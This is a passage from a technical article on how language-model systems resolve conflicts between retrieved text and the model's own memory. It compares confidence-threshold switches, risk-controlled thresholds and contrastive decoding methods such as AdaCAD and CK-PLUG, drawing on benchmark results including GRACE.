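The higher threshold is clearly better when a fifth of the questions conflict, but worse than no switch when only a twentieth do, even though the switch works the same way in both cases. At these rates, the best choice is no switch if fewer than about 4.5% of questions conflict, a threshold of 0.5 up to about 14%, and 0.9 beyond that. Pham and Tran prove more generally that fixed rules are dominated, meaning that another method does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.

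On a consistent question, the text and the model's memory agree, so $\ell$ is zero if the system falls back on the same closed-book answer that made the question consistent. The 20-point loss arises when the system instead writes a new reply without the text, perhaps with some randomness or a different prompt, and one in five of those replies is wrong where the original answer was right. A loss can also arise if "consistent" means only that the text is right, because the model may not know the answer without the text.

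### When the text is right

On some conflicting questions, the text is right and the model's memory is wrong, as with the news story about Kazakhstan's capital. If the switch fires on one of these, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose half of the 200 conflicting texts are right, the switch fires on them as often as on the wrong ones, and every firing on a right text loses a correct answer. At a threshold of 0.5, the switch corrects 21 answers and loses 38, a net loss of 17. At 0.9, the net loss is about 70.

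At a threshold of 0.5, the switch breaks even on this mix of questions if about 67% of the conflicting texts are wrong. At 0.9, the figure is about 78%. Both percentages would be lower if the model were less confident in answers it takes from wrong texts than in answers it takes from right ones.

### Why closed-book confidence can't detect a conflict

For a question $q$, closed-book confidence is

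$$C(q) = \max_i P(i \mid q).$$

Closed-book confidence doesn't depend on the supplied text, so a closed-book switch fires on both the consistent and the conflicting version of a question or on neither. In a test where every question has both versions, the two firing rates are equal at every threshold, and closed-book confidence detects conflict with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. If the rates differ in some other test, the consistent and conflicting groups must contain different questions.

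A system can find conflicts by comparing the model's closed-book answer with its answer from the text. Confidence can only help decide which of the two to keep. Where they agree, switching to the closed-book answer doesn't change the result. The net gain from switching is therefore the number of conflicts where the system switches and only memory is right, minus the number where it switches and only the text is right.

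Lowering the threshold makes a closed-book switch choose the model's own answer over the prompt's text more often. If the confidence score is calibrated, the best threshold is the probability that the text is right, which is about 0.5 when half the texts are wrong and about 0.95 when one in twenty is.

### Measured gains and losses

Huang, Chen and colleagues also tested a closed-book switch on their six sets of questions, with the same right and wrong texts. Their confidence score was the probability of the whole answer, not of its first token. They either set the threshold at 0.5 or tuned it on 50 to 100 separate questions per set, with half of the texts wrong.

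The table shows averages across the six sets. "Warning prompt" is the paper's prompt that puts the question first and warns about the text. The last column, calculated from the two accuracy columns, is the share of texts that would have to be wrong for the method to be as accurate as an ordinary answer with the text.

| Model and method | Right texts | Wrong texts | Mean | Break-even share of wrong texts |
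|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no switch | 91.8% | 10.2% | 51.0% | |
| Llama-3-8B, threshold 0.5 | 74.1% | 43.3% | 58.7% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned threshold | 81.8% | 39.4% | 60.6% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, warning prompt | 86.4% | 25.0% | 55.7% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini, no switch | 93.3% | 10.1% | 51.7% | |
| GPT-4o mini, threshold 0.5 | 81.4% | 52.5% | 66.9% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned threshold | 83.8% | 51.7% | 67.8% | 19% |
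| GPT-4o mini, warning prompt | 91.6% | 46.2% | 68.9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, no switch | 92.6% | 15.2% | 53.9% | |
| GPT-4o, threshold 0.5 | 82.6% | 66.0% | 74.3% | 16% |

The switch raised the mean for all three models, by 20 points for GPT-4o. But when half the texts are wrong, a knowledgeable model can do well by ignoring all of them. GPT-4o's closed-book answers scored 70.8%, only 3.5 points below the switch. On TriviaQA, the switch did no better than closed-book answers, scoring 90.5% compared with 90.7%.

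If only 5% of the texts were wrong, the same switch would lower GPT-4o's accuracy by about 7 points. A higher threshold would reduce that loss, but a developer would have to tune it on a realistic mix of texts.

A with-text switch did much worse in the same experiments. At a threshold of 0.5, it averaged 50.0% for Llama-3-8B, slightly lower than with no switch, and 53.2% for GPT-4o mini. It reached 62.1% for GPT-4o, but that model answered so much better from memory than from these texts that even switching at random would have helped.

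The confidence score was the weak point. With the text in the prompt, its average AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.54 for the three models, little better than guessing. Closed-book confidence scored about 0.75 for Llama-3-8B and 0.8 for the other two. The firing rates in the invented example would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.75, so the example probably overstates how well with-text switches work. However, the prompt included an instruction to follow the text even if it was wrong, which may have reduced the uncertainty that such a switch relies on.

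### What tuning changes

Tuning raised the closed-book switch's mean by about 2 points for Llama-3-8B and about 1 point for each of the GPT models, taking GPT-4o to 75.6%. For both GPT models, the entire gain came from ClashEval, where their memory was weakest. On the other five sets, tuning made almost no difference on average, and it lowered GPT-4o mini's score on Natural Questions from 66.7% to 64.8%. Huang, Chen and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 1 for GPT-4o mini and found no value that was best for every set.

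They also tried calibrating Llama's confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence scores to observed accuracy. This brought the mean to 60.8%, almost the same as tuning. This is expected because a rising function keeps the answers in nearly the same order, so a threshold of 0.5 on the new scores is equivalent to some other threshold on the old ones. The two methods gave identical results on three of the six sets.

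If a confidence score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, calibrating it won't change that. Huang, Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time and whose confidence is always 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

A poor result at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't always mean the signal is poor. Replacing answer probability with agreement among sampled answers lowered Llama's mean to 55.7% at that threshold. Tuning the threshold raised it to 60.7%, the same as answer probability with a tuned threshold.

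Huang, Chen and colleagues also compared their answer-level threshold with a token-level one from a system called ActiveRAG, where each token must be probable enough on its own. An answer with four tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, would pass a token-level threshold of 0.5 but fail an answer-level threshold of 0.5, because the whole answer has a probability of only 0.41. The answer-level threshold was slightly more accurate, at 66.9% against 66.4% for GPT-4o mini and 74.3% against 74.0% for GPT-4o.

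This suggests that a first-token threshold could work about as well on short answers, though they didn't test one. It would need a higher setting, because the probability of a whole answer can't exceed that of its least likely token, which can't exceed that of its first token. At the same setting, a first-token switch would therefore keep every closed-book answer that the other two keep, and probably some more.

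### Why a rule won for one model and reasoning for another

The choice can also be left to the model, either with the warning prompt or by having the model write out why it believes its closed-book answer, check the text against the same facts and then choose. The second method averaged 53.5% for Llama-3-8B, below both the warning prompt and the threshold, but 69.5% for GPT-4o mini, above even the tuned threshold. For GPT-4o, the better of the two methods reached 78.1%.

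Huang, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Llama's weaker reasoning. When asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, Llama correctly recalled that he was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but then accepted a false document about Philadelphia because it had no information about him in any other city and the document was detailed. The fact it recalled was enough to reject the document, but Llama didn't draw that conclusion. A threshold avoids this step by keeping a confident closed-book answer, so the model doesn't have to defend it.

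Further training supports this explanation. When Llama was trained to prefer good examples of its own reasoning over bad ones, the mean for written reasoning rose from 53.5% to 62.4%, above the tuned threshold.

In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same reasoning prompt on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and five sets of questions. Compared with ordinary answering with the text, the prompt lowered accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, while token probability correction raised it in 12. Small models therefore seem to need an outside rule more than large ones do. Current frontier models reason far better than GPT-4o, so they would probably gain more from judging the text themselves, although neither experiment included them.

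A model that reads the text before choosing also has information that a closed-book threshold lacks. In the table, the warning prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by less than 2 points when the texts were right, while the threshold of 0.5 lowered it by 12. The warning prompt's gains on wrong texts therefore offset its losses on right ones when only 5% of texts are wrong. For a system whose documents are mostly reliable, the warning prompt's advantage is much bigger than the 2-point difference in the means suggests.

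### Thresholds with an error guarantee

A tuned threshold can look good on a small set of questions by luck. In *COIN* (2026), Wang, Duan and colleagues allow for this by choosing a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a target $\alpha$:

1. Collect the model's answers to questions with known answers, with an uncertainty score for each.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the accepted answers, $m$, and the errors among them, $w$.
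3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. This is the highest true error rate at which $w$ or fewer errors in $m$ answers would still have a probability of at least $\delta$.
4. Loosen the threshold as far as possible while the bound stays at or below $\alpha$.

In symbols, the bound is

$$R_{\text{upper}} = \sup\{R : \Pr(\text{Binomial}(m, R) \le w) \ge \delta\}.$$

With a target of 10% and $\delta = 0.05$, four errors in 100 accepted answers meet the target because the bound is about 8.9%, but a fifth error raises it to about 10.2%. Even with no errors, the method needs at least 29 accepted answers to meet the target.

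Wang, Duan and colleagues tested a form of first-token confidence on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA. They had models generate a single token and measured the entropy of the prediction. With a target error rate of 15%, Qwen2.5-14B kept 85% of its right answers, and the average error rate was 14.2%. The questions came without supplied text, so the result applies to deciding when to trust the model's memory.

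No method can reach a strict target without rejecting many answers if the model is often wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the minimum. Suppose the overall error rate is $\mu$ and the system accepts a share $p$ of answers. At most $\alpha p$ of all answers can be accepted errors, and at most $1-p$ can be rejected errors, so $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$. The share it must reject is therefore at least

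$$1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Kotte's models were wrong on 44.1% of TriviaQA questions on average. Even with a perfect confidence score, at least 37.9% of their answers would have to be rejected to bring the error rate among the rest down to 10%. On NQ-Open, which was harder, the models were wrong 80.4% of the time, and at least 78.2% of answers would have to be rejected. Across 716 combinations of model, task, score and strict target, Kotte could certify a threshold in only 51 to 80, depending on the statistical bound.

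For a closed-book switch, such a guarantee limits how often the system keeps a wrong answer from memory. But relying on memory is still the worse choice if the texts would have been wrong less often.

### A guarantee for a with-text switch

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, directly compare the prompt with the model's own knowledge. For classification tasks, their system puts the text in the prompt and reads the probability of each possible label layer by layer. As soon as the largest probability reaches the threshold, the system answers with that label. If the probability doesn't reach the threshold at any layer, the system ignores the text and uses the closed-book answer.

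This is a with-text switch that can also stop at an early layer, before the later layers have processed a misleading text. Earlier research found that harmful examples in a prompt do most of their damage in the later layers.

Wynn and colleagues define the loss on each question as the error of the switch minus the error of the closed-book answer. The loss is 1 if using the text turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 otherwise. They then choose a threshold that keeps the average loss below a limit $\epsilon$ with high probability. With a limit of 0.05, using the text may lower accuracy by at most 5 percentage points compared with memory alone. A threshold too high for any layer to reach always meets the limit, because the system then answers every question from memory.

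Standard methods for choosing such a threshold require losses between 0 and 1, and earlier work simply replaced negative losses with zero. Suppose the text helps on 30% of questions and hurts on 20%. The true average loss is −0.10, an improvement, but it becomes 0.20 if the negative values count as zero, and the method would reject a useful threshold. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale both the loss and the limit:

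$$\ell' = \frac{\ell+1}{2}, \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon+1}{2}.$$

A loss of −1 becomes 0, no change becomes 0.5, and a limit of 0.05 becomes 0.525. Helpful texts can now offset harmful ones. In tests on eight classification tasks and one set of open questions, the method stayed within its limits and ran more than 50% faster than previous approaches.

The guarantee holds on average over the mix of helpful and harmful texts in the calibration data. If harmful texts become more common after deployment, the limit may no longer hold. Because the limit is based on a comparison with the model's memory, a switch can also meet it while losing much of the benefit of helpful texts. That would be a serious weakness in a search system, which people usually build because the model's memory isn't good enough.

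### Using a threshold on other questions and models

Statistical guarantees of this kind assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Kotte tested cases where they don't by choosing thresholds on one set of questions and using them on another where the overall error rate was above the target. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't fix this at any of the seven step sizes Kotte tried, although it helped when the questions changed gradually.

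Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give an example with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They showed the model a question and its own answer, and measured the gap between the logits of "True" and "False" as the next token. They used 500 TriviaQA questions to convert this gap into a probability, then applied the same formula to NQ-Open. A right answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong one scores $-\tau$ and declining scores 0. The expected score for answering is $p-\tau$, where $p$ is the chance of being right, so the system should answer when $p$ is above $\tau$.

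At a threshold of 0.65, the system answered 40.2% of new TriviaQA questions and got 77% of those right. On NQ-Open, it answered 21.2% and got 37% of those right, far below the 65% it needed to break even. Some of the NQ-Open answers marked wrong were probably right but in an unexpected form. A partial check by hand found 19 such answers, but grading is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

At a threshold of 0.85, the same system answered two of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Terven and colleagues then trained a separate scorer on the model's right and wrong answers. With this scorer, the system answered 20.9% of the questions at the same threshold, with an error rate of 11.3%. On NQ-Open, though, even with the trained scorer, the system did worse overall than if it had declined every question.

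Thresholds can also fail on familiar questions if the model is often confidently wrong. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tuned thresholds on several entropy-based scores to reach error targets between 5% and 30%. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the actual error rate stayed well above the strictest targets. With Qwen3-4B, the entropy across the meanings of several sampled answers was almost zero for many right and wrong answers, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. Adding a probe for correctness generally improved the results.

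The same score was also more useful for some models than for others. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.884 for Llama-3.2-3B but 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B. A developer who changes the model therefore needs to recheck how well the score works, as well as the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues found a threshold that needed no retuning across four Llama and Qwen models, but they applied it to a learned score instead of a raw probability. Their system, SABER, samples three lines of reasoning from memory and three from the text. Two small predictors then use the model's internal activity to estimate separately whether each source gives a right answer. If only one estimate passes the threshold, SABER uses that source. If both pass, it uses the source with the higher estimate, and if neither does, it can decline to answer.

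In Pham and Tran's GRACE benchmark, neither the model's closed-book answer nor its answer from the text alone was right on 37.9% of records with Qwen and 45.8% with Llama.

Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of score as Pham and Tran, in which a wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining to answer scores zero. Using SABER with a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.1-8B answered 65.0% of questions with an error rate of 16.2%. Using the warning prompt with an added option to say "I don't know", it answered 59.8% with an error rate of 28.8%. SABER's average score per question changed by less than 0.01 on each model as the threshold moved from 0.40 to 0.55.

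Under that scoring, 0.5 is also the confidence at which answering and declining have the same expected score for a calibrated system. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a right answer earned, the threshold would have to be 0.75. Each model had its own predictors, which Zhu and colleagues trained on labelled examples from the same collections they used for testing. The stable threshold is therefore good evidence that learned scores can mean the same thing across models, but not that they keep that meaning on unfamiliar questions.

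## GRACE: why disagreement between two first-token distributions does not show which source is right

The switches described so far use one or two confidence values. A system that runs the model both with and without the text has two full distributions over the first token, so it can measure how far apart they are. A large gap suggests the text has changed the model's answer. Pham and Tran argue that the gap can't show whether the new answer is better, and they can test this with GRACE.

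### One question, four sets of facts

GRACE takes its questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, a collection of questions that a database can answer, and its facts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question comes with four versions of a small set of facts:

- **Right:** the original facts, including those that lead to the answer.
- **Missing:** the same facts without one that the answer depends on.
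- **Wrong:** the facts that lead to the answer, replaced by copies that lead to a wrong one.
- **Mixed:** the right facts and the wrong copies together.

When the question is who wrote *The Double Helix*, the wrong version names Vladimir Lenin instead of James Watson. The question and the model's closed-book answer are the same in all four versions, so any difference in the results comes from the facts. Pham and Tran can also mix right and wrong versions in different proportions to imitate systems whose texts are right 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

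The main tests use 675 questions (2,700 records) with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The score is again the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Qwen's closed-book answers were 43.4% right and 44.6% wrong, so a system can't score well by always answering from memory.

Many of the errors are crude. For example, 101 of the 675 wrong versions insert "George Washington" as the answer, whatever the question. Errors in real documents are usually more plausible and would probably be harder for a model to detect.

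### How AdaCAD amplifies the text

Contrastive decoding compares two distributions and favours the tokens that one of them makes more likely than the other. In context-aware decoding (CAD), both come from the same model, one with the text in the prompt and one without it. If $p_c(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ with the text and $p_m(y)$ its probability without, the new distribution is

$$q(y) \propto p_c(y)\left[\frac{p_c(y)}{p_m(y)}\right]^{\alpha}.$$

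At $\alpha = 0$, this is the model's ordinary distribution with the text. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to tokens that the text made more likely. CAD normally uses $\alpha = 1$ for question answering.

A fixed strength can hurt performance when the text and the model's memory already agree. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported such losses in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*. They proposed a detector that uses closed-book entropy to find the tokens where the two sources conflict, but their method still favours the text at those tokens.

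AdaCAD, published in 2025, instead sets $\alpha$ at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\ln 2$, about 0.693, when they have no tokens in common. AdaCAD therefore leaves the answer almost unchanged when the text makes little difference and amplifies the text's influence most when the difference is large.

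Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Melbourne 0.1 from memory, then 0.2 and 0.8 after reading the old encyclopedia entry. The average distribution $M$ gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two original distributions from $M$ are about 0.293 and 0.258, and their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is about 0.275. With that value as $\alpha$, AdaCAD raises Melbourne's probability from 0.80 to about 0.91.

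With the distributions swapped, a different model gives the wrong answer, Melbourne, a probability of 0.8 without the text, and the right answer, Canberra, 0.9 with an up-to-date entry in the prompt. The divergence is still 0.275, because exchanging $P$ and $Q$ only changes the order of the two sums. AdaCAD raises Canberra from 0.90 to about 0.96. In both cases, it multiplies the odds of the text's answer by about 2.7, which strengthens an error in the first case and a correction in the second.

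Some tests count following the passage as a success whether the passage is right or wrong. In NQ-Swap, the expected answer is the wrong name given in the passage. *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) reports that AdaCAD raised Llama-3-8B's score on this test from 47.8% to 62.3%, and CAD raised it to 77.9%. On TriviaQA with correct passages, CAD lowered the same model's score from 85.7% to 40.2%, while AdaCAD lowered it only to 82.5%. Adjusting the strength avoided most of the damage when the passage was right, but NQ-Swap can't show the harm of following a wrong one.

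### What the divergence detects

Pham and Tran measured the divergence at the first generated token, using AdaCAD's prompts. Llama's replies often don't begin with the answer, so for Llama they report the divergence both for all records and for only those where the reply begins with a name. The last two columns cover only wrong facts and split the questions by the model's closed-book answer.

| Model and records | Rise from right to wrong facts | Wrong facts, memory right | Wrong facts, memory wrong |
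|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reply begins with a name | 0.069 | 0.375 | 0.367 |
| Llama, all records | 0.051 | 0.345 | 0.343 |
| Qwen, all records | 0.008 | 0.169 | 0.169 |

The divergence is a weak detector of wrong facts. For Llama, its AUROC over all records was 0.60, and for Qwen the rise was tiny. When the facts are wrong, the divergence is practically the same whether or not the model can answer correctly without the text. AdaCAD therefore amplifies a wrong text about as strongly when the model could have corrected it as when it could not.

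This comparison is slightly different from the one a switch needs. The facts are wrong in both groups, whereas a switch has to distinguish cases where only the text is right from cases where only memory is. The formula's symmetry guarantees equal values only if the two kinds of conflict mirror each other, as in the Canberra example. If the wrong texts in some collection were much less plausible than the model's own mistakes, even a symmetric measure could help show which source is right. Pham and Tran's proof therefore assumes that the measure is independent of which source is right. Their data make that assumption reasonable for GRACE, but it needs checking elsewhere.

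The next table covers the 267 questions that Llama answered correctly from memory, each asked with wrong facts. The plain reader works the same way as in the ClashEval retest.

| Method | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 19.9% | 68.2% | 12.0% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% |

All three methods rarely recovered the right answer and differed mainly in how often they declined to answer. Pham and Tran conclude that amplification turned declined questions into wrong answers, but part of the difference may come from the prompts. The plain reader's prompt allows the model to decline, while CAD and AdaCAD ran with AdaCAD's prompts. CAD amplifies the text more than AdaCAD does (its $\alpha$ is 1, while AdaCAD's can't exceed 0.693), yet it gave fewer wrong answers. A run with AdaCAD's prompt and no amplification would show how much of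 the 50-point gap the method causes.

Another experiment suggests that a model can follow wrong texts nearly every time even without amplification. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on facts they knew, with false passages in the prompt. Ordinary decoding gave the right answer only 1.0% to 5.3% of the time, and AdaCAD 0.8% to 3.3%. Amplification lowered accuracy only slightly because it was already close to zero.

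The strongest sign that the weight matters on GRACE is that AdaCAD's score on the wrong-fact records fell as first-token divergence rose. With the records split into thirds from lowest divergence to highest, AdaCAD scored −38.2, −67.1 and −79.1. The plain reader scored −18.2, −14.2 and −24.9, with no clear trend. AdaCAD's decline disappeared when Pham and Tran averaged the divergence over all the generated tokens, which fits the idea that the first token largely determines a short answer.

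Given correct facts, AdaCAD scored 66.8, the highest of any method tested on Llama and well above the plain reader's 55.7. It is therefore a good choice for a collection whose facts someone has already checked.

### The prior and the evidence

Pham and Tran treat the choice between sources as a problem in Bayesian probability. On a conflicting question, let $c$ mean that the text is right, $m$ that memory is right, and $E$ whatever the system has measured. Then

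$$\frac{P(c\mid E)}{P(m\mid E)}=\frac{P(c)}{P(m)}\times\frac{P(E\mid c)}{P(E\mid m)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend on how often the texts and the model's memory are right in a particular system. The second is the evidence from the current question. If a measurement is equally likely whichever source is right, the second factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

If the model knows half the answers from memory and its errors are independent of the text's, the prior odds in favour of the text are nine to one when texts are right 90% of the time, but even when they are right half the time. The same closed-book confidence can therefore favour the text in one system and memory in another.

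No measurement on a single question can supply the prior, and a rule that ignores it has a predictable weakness. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts that are right, among texts that give an answer. If a rule scores $S(1)$ on right texts and $S(0)$ on wrong ones, its score on a mixture is

$$S(\pi)=\pi S(1)+(1-\pi)S(0),$$

which is a straight line. The table applies this formula to Qwen's scores on GRACE for the plain reader and for Astute RAG, a method that has the model write down what it knows and combines this with the retrieved text.

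| Share of right facts | Plain reader | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −63.9 | −8.4 |
| 25% | −30.3 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 15.9 |
| 75% | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| 100% | 70.5 | 40.1 |

The lines cross when about 65% of the facts are right. Someone who knew the share could use Astute RAG below that point and the plain reader above it, so their score would follow one line and then turn upwards along the other. The best attainable score at each share is the highest of all such lines, so its graph is convex, meaning it can bend upwards but never downwards. A fixed rule reaches this graph only at the shares where that rule is best.

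The proof assumes that systems differ only in the share of their texts that are right. A collection with more errors may also have different kinds of error, which would change the scores on right and wrong texts too. The proof also doesn't show how much a fixed rule loses. A system that could recognise every wrong text could make the best available choice on each question without knowing what share of the texts are right. This prior matters most when the evidence about each question is weak.

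### Where first-token confidence fits

Closed-book confidence avoids the symmetry problem because it measures only one of the two sources. In the Canberra example, when memory was right, the maximum probability was 0.9 from memory and 0.8 after the model read the text. When memory was wrong, the two values were reversed. The divergence is the same in both cases, but keeping the more confident answer gives Canberra each time.

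Jiang and colleagues tested this comparison of maximum probabilities on real models. At each token, their method checks whether the maximum probability is higher with the text or without it, and uses the divergence only to decide how far to move:

$$q(y)\propto p_m(y)^{1-\tau}p_c(y)^{\tau},\qquad \tau = 1 \pm \frac{\mathrm{JSD}}{\ln 2}.$$

The sign is positive if the model is more confident with the text than without it, which amplifies the text's influence as AdaCAD does. Otherwise the sign is negative, which moves the answer back towards the model's memory. In the first Canberra case, $\tau$ is about 0.60 and the probability of Canberra rises from 0.20 to 0.51, just enough to change the answer. In the second, $\tau$ is about 1.40 and the probability of Canberra rises from 0.90 to 0.97.

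For each model, they kept the facts that it got right in all three wordings of a question or wrong in all three. They then measured how often the model gave exactly the expected answer.

| Model | False text, memory right: ordinary | With their method | True text, memory wrong: ordinary | With their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.5% | 33.3% | 59.5% | 75.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.3% | 22.5% | 91.3% | 88.0% |
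| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0% | 15.8% | 89.5% | 85.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.8% | 17.0% | 86.5% | 84.3% |

In a direct comparison, the change in maximum probability and the change in entropy both separated the two kinds of conflict better than a threshold on the divergence did. Checking only whether the most likely token had changed was barely better than guessing.

This is good evidence that maximum probability contains some information about which source is right, though only a modest amount, since at least two-thirds of the answers with false texts still failed. The selection of facts probably helped too, because a model's confidence should differ more between facts it reliably knows and facts it reliably gets wrong than between ordinary questions. The method can also lower scores when the text is right. On Natural Questions with correct passages, Qwen's score fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

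Even with evidence about one source, a switch still needs a sensible decision rule. A switch with a fixed threshold has one score on right texts and another on wrong texts, so its overall score, like that of any fixed rule, changes in a straight line with the share of right texts. The break-even shares in Huang, Chen and colleagues' threshold tests are the points where this line crosses the line for ordinary answering. The proof doesn't apply if the threshold is reset to match the share of right texts, because that adjustment uses the prior.

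Pham and Tran tried a threshold switch on two older question sets and abandoned it. The switch answered from memory when a signal suggested the model knew the answer. Their best signal was the lowest token probability in the answer, with an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.76 for a probe of the model's internal activity and 0.73 for agreement among five samples. The overall score stayed near 27 whichever signal they used. They add that when a switch selects the text, it hides whatever the model knows about that question.

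A different kind of switch did better on a multiple-choice version of GRACE. It used a prompt to send each question either to Qwen's own knowledge or to the retrieved facts, and its accuracy was 59.5% with right facts and 55.5% with wrong ones. Ordinary retrieval scored 68.5% and 16.8%. The two methods would be equally accurate if about 81% of the facts were right, so the switch would reduce accuracy in a system with more reliable facts than that. Its losses came from questions the model couldn't answer from its own knowledge, where the switch sometimes chose that knowledge over a correct text.

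### CK-PLUG and the change in entropy

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs. Context*, propose CK-PLUG, which they later presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It adjusts individual tokens according to how the text changes the model's entropy. If $H_m$ is the entropy without the text and $H_c$ the entropy with it, the "confidence gain" is

$$CG = H_m - H_c.$$

A positive gain means that the text made the model more certain, and CK-PLUG then leaves the distribution alone. A negative gain means that the model became less certain, which the method treats as a possible conflict. It then gives each likely token the score

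$$\alpha\ln p_m(y)+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{p_c(y)}{p_m(y)}$$

and applies softmax. A user can set $\alpha$ by hand, with higher values favouring memory. In automatic mode, $\alpha = H_c/(H_m+H_c)$, so memory gets more weight when it is the more certain source.

The swapped example shows that this measure isn't symmetric, so the proof about symmetric measures doesn't cover it. When the model reads the outdated entry, its entropy rises from 0.469 to 0.722 bits, the gain is −0.253, and automatic mode lowers Melbourne's probability from 0.80 to about 0.52. When the distributions are reversed, the gain is +0.253 and CK-PLUG keeps the text's answer.

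Bi and colleagues use a stricter rule, $CG < \varepsilon H_c$, and needed different values of $\varepsilon$ for different models: −2 for Llama 2 7B, −1 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and −3 for Qwen2.5-7B. As printed, this rule could never trigger the method, because entropy can't be negative and so the gain can't fall below $-H_c$. They probably meant the closed-book entropy, $H_m$. Then −1 means that the text must more than double the entropy, −3 means that it must more than quadruple it, and the outdated entry in the example wouldn't trigger the method.

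The manual setting gives considerable control over whether answers come from memory or the passage. Bi and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions with false passages. Among Llama 3 8B's answers that matched one of the two sources, 43.5% came from memory with ordinary decoding, 9.9% at $\alpha = 0$ and 71.9% at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0$, 82.4% of all answers matched one of the sources when changes were restricted to tokens with a negative gain, but only 53.8% did without that restriction.

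Automatic mode had much smaller effects. Across four short-answer tasks and four models, with ordinary retrieved passages, it raised accuracy in 12 of 16 cases, and by about 1.3 points on average. The tests that motivated the entropy signal compared false passages that contradicted the model with true passages that supported it. They didn't separately test cases like the Kazakhstan one, where a true text contradicts a confident but outdated memory. Such a text could also raise entropy, and CK-PLUG would then move the answer towards the outdated name.

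On GRACE, CK-PLUG in automatic mode scored well below the plain reader.

| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B | All | Right | Missing | Wrong | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 27.5 | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 |
| AdaCAD | 15.0 | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 |
| CK-PLUG | 11.4 | 53.3 | 19.0 | −41.3 | 14.5 |

CK-PLUG lost about 20 points less than AdaCAD on wrong facts, as expected, since it can move towards memory. It was still worse than the plain reader on every version, though it used the short question-and-answer prompt from its own paper, which doesn't give the model the option to decline. On ClashEval it almost tied with the plain reader, at −41.3 against −40.2. Pham and Tran didn't test whether CK-PLUG's weight depends on which source is right, so the low GRACE score is evidence against the complete method with its prompt, but only weak evidence against the change in entropy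 as a signal.

### Writing down what the model knows

Pham and Tran's own system collects separate evidence about memory and lets the user state the prior. It works in four steps:

1. The model sees the question and the supplied facts and writes short notes on what it knows, including any fact it believes is wrong. It does this six times, and the system counts how many runs produce each note.
2. A small trained network estimates the chance that each note is true and attaches a matching phrase, such as "I believe".
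3. The model reads the question, the unedited facts and the notes, then reports separately what the facts say and what it knows.
4. A trained selector gives each candidate answer a probability of being right, adjusts the candidates that come from the facts for the stated prior, and declines if no candidate is above 0.5.

The adjustment uses log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The selector learned from data in which a quarter of the fact sets were right, so for a stated share $\pi$ the new probability $P'$ of an answer from the facts is

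$$\operatorname{logit}P' = \operatorname{logit}P+\operatorname{logit}\pi-\operatorname{logit}0.25.$$

Suppose the answer from the facts has a probability of 0.4 and the answer from memory has 0.6. If the user says that 90% of the facts are right, the probability of the answer from the facts rises to about 0.95, and that answer wins. If the user says 10%, it falls to 0.18 and the answer from memory wins. The formula leaves the memory answer's probability at 0.6 in both cases, although when the two answers conflict, that probability should fall as the facts become more reliable. Pham and Tran acknowledge that this favours memory.

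With the prior at 0.25, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, while the plain reader scored 22.6 and 27.5. The next table shows the system's lead over the best competing method at each share of right facts. These tests used only the right and wrong versions, with the prior set to the true share.

| Share of right facts | Lead with Qwen | Lead with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7 | 10.7 |
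| 25% | 25.8 | 11.7 |
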